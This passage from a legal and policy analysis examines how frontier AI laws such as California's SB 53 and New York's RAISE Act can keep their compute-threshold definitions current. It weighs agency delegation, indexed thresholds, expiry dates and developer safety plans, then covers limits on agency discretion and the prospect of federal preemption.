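SB 53's updating clause requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested groups, how early and how easily a company can tell whether the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

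The clause also does not require the department to review the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident, so its annual review need not cover the gap for stolen weights. New York's reports, which start in 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

Delegation is faster because an agency can change the text itself. The act lets New York's new office make rules and consider extra reporting duties, such as providing information after an incident, but the office cannot change the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute. Delegated powers can also come with delays. In 1997 Congress restricted exports of computers above a fixed speed to certain countries, and by 1999 the limit covered a desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4. The president could raise the limit only after giving Congress 180 days' notice.

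A threshold can also adjust automatically, without a new decision each time. Companies must notify the US government of mergers above a certain size, and that threshold rises with the size of the economy, from $50 million in 2000 to $126.4 million in 2025. A law on AI could similarly cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that this would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, a number far steadier than under a fixed threshold. However, developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so a company might not know whether it was covered. A relative threshold would also stop covering older models as newer ones grew, even though an older model that could help someone make a weapon would be as dangerous as before.

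An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, as Dickinson and Frazier want. But a protection can also lapse because legislators fail to agree, as the federal assault weapons ban did in 2004. Expiry is safer for a clause that restricts other lawmakers than for one that protects the public.

The remaining method is to base a developer's legal duties on its own published plan. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such plans. A company can revise its plan as soon as it discovers a new risk, and both states can penalise it for breaking the plan. But it can also weaken the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty encourages companies to make vague promises, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a commitment to act "as appropriate". New York's attorney general can challenge such wording by citing the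 state's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail".

### How much an agency may decide

Federal legislators who want to delegate decisions to an agency have to draft the delegation carefully, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example to define a term, fill in details or do what is "appropriate". Courts then check that the agency stayed within that grant and reasoned properly.

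Suppose Congress defined frontier models by the 10^26 figure and told the Commerce Department only to administer the act. If the department then announced that equally capable distilled models below that figure also counted, a judge would reject the announcement because it contradicts the statute's numerical definition. Congress could avoid this by allowing the department to revise the figure or add criteria so that the term continues to cover the most capable models.

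The major-questions doctrine also requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. The Court applied this rule in *West Virginia v EPA* (2022), when it refused to let the environmental agency use an old, general provision to move electricity generation away from coal. An agency that used a general power to set "safety standards" to stop a company's largest training run would invite the same objection. The SAFE AI Act's express reference to limits on the growth of capabilities would make such an order much easier to defend. Congress must also give the agency a principle to follow, though the Court has treated that as a modest requirement, most recently when it upheld the funding of telephone and internet subsidies in 2025.

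These rulings do not govern state agencies, but New York's courts set their own limits on agencies. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on any, and in 2014 it rejected New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks on similar grounds. The RAISE Act lists the reporting duties that the office may add, which should help the office if a developer sues over one of them.

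### If federal law overrides the states

Updating clauses in state laws matter only while those laws remain in force. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Obernolte released before the FRONTIER Act, would have replaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law with federal rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year override of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 turned one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and its sponsors also wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

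The patchwork argument has some merit. If ten states chose different triggers, a developer would need a separate legal analysis for each. Reason Foundation suggests states could avoid this by following common national and international standards. New York came close to that by adopting California's definitions, which weakens the case for overriding state laws.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed up to then, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping override of state law. The autodialer's history supports his concern, because Florida responded to the Supreme Court's ruling within months while Congress left the federal definition unchanged. If federal law froze California's definitions and barred states from going further, only Congress could extend them to distilled models. A three-year limit on the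 override would reduce this risk, though AI can change a great deal in three years.

By December the three bills in Congress no longer proposed to override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. SB 53 already allows a narrower substitution of federal rules for state ones. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a developer's compliance with federal incident-reporting rules if they are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and it must withdraw that acceptance if they no longer are.
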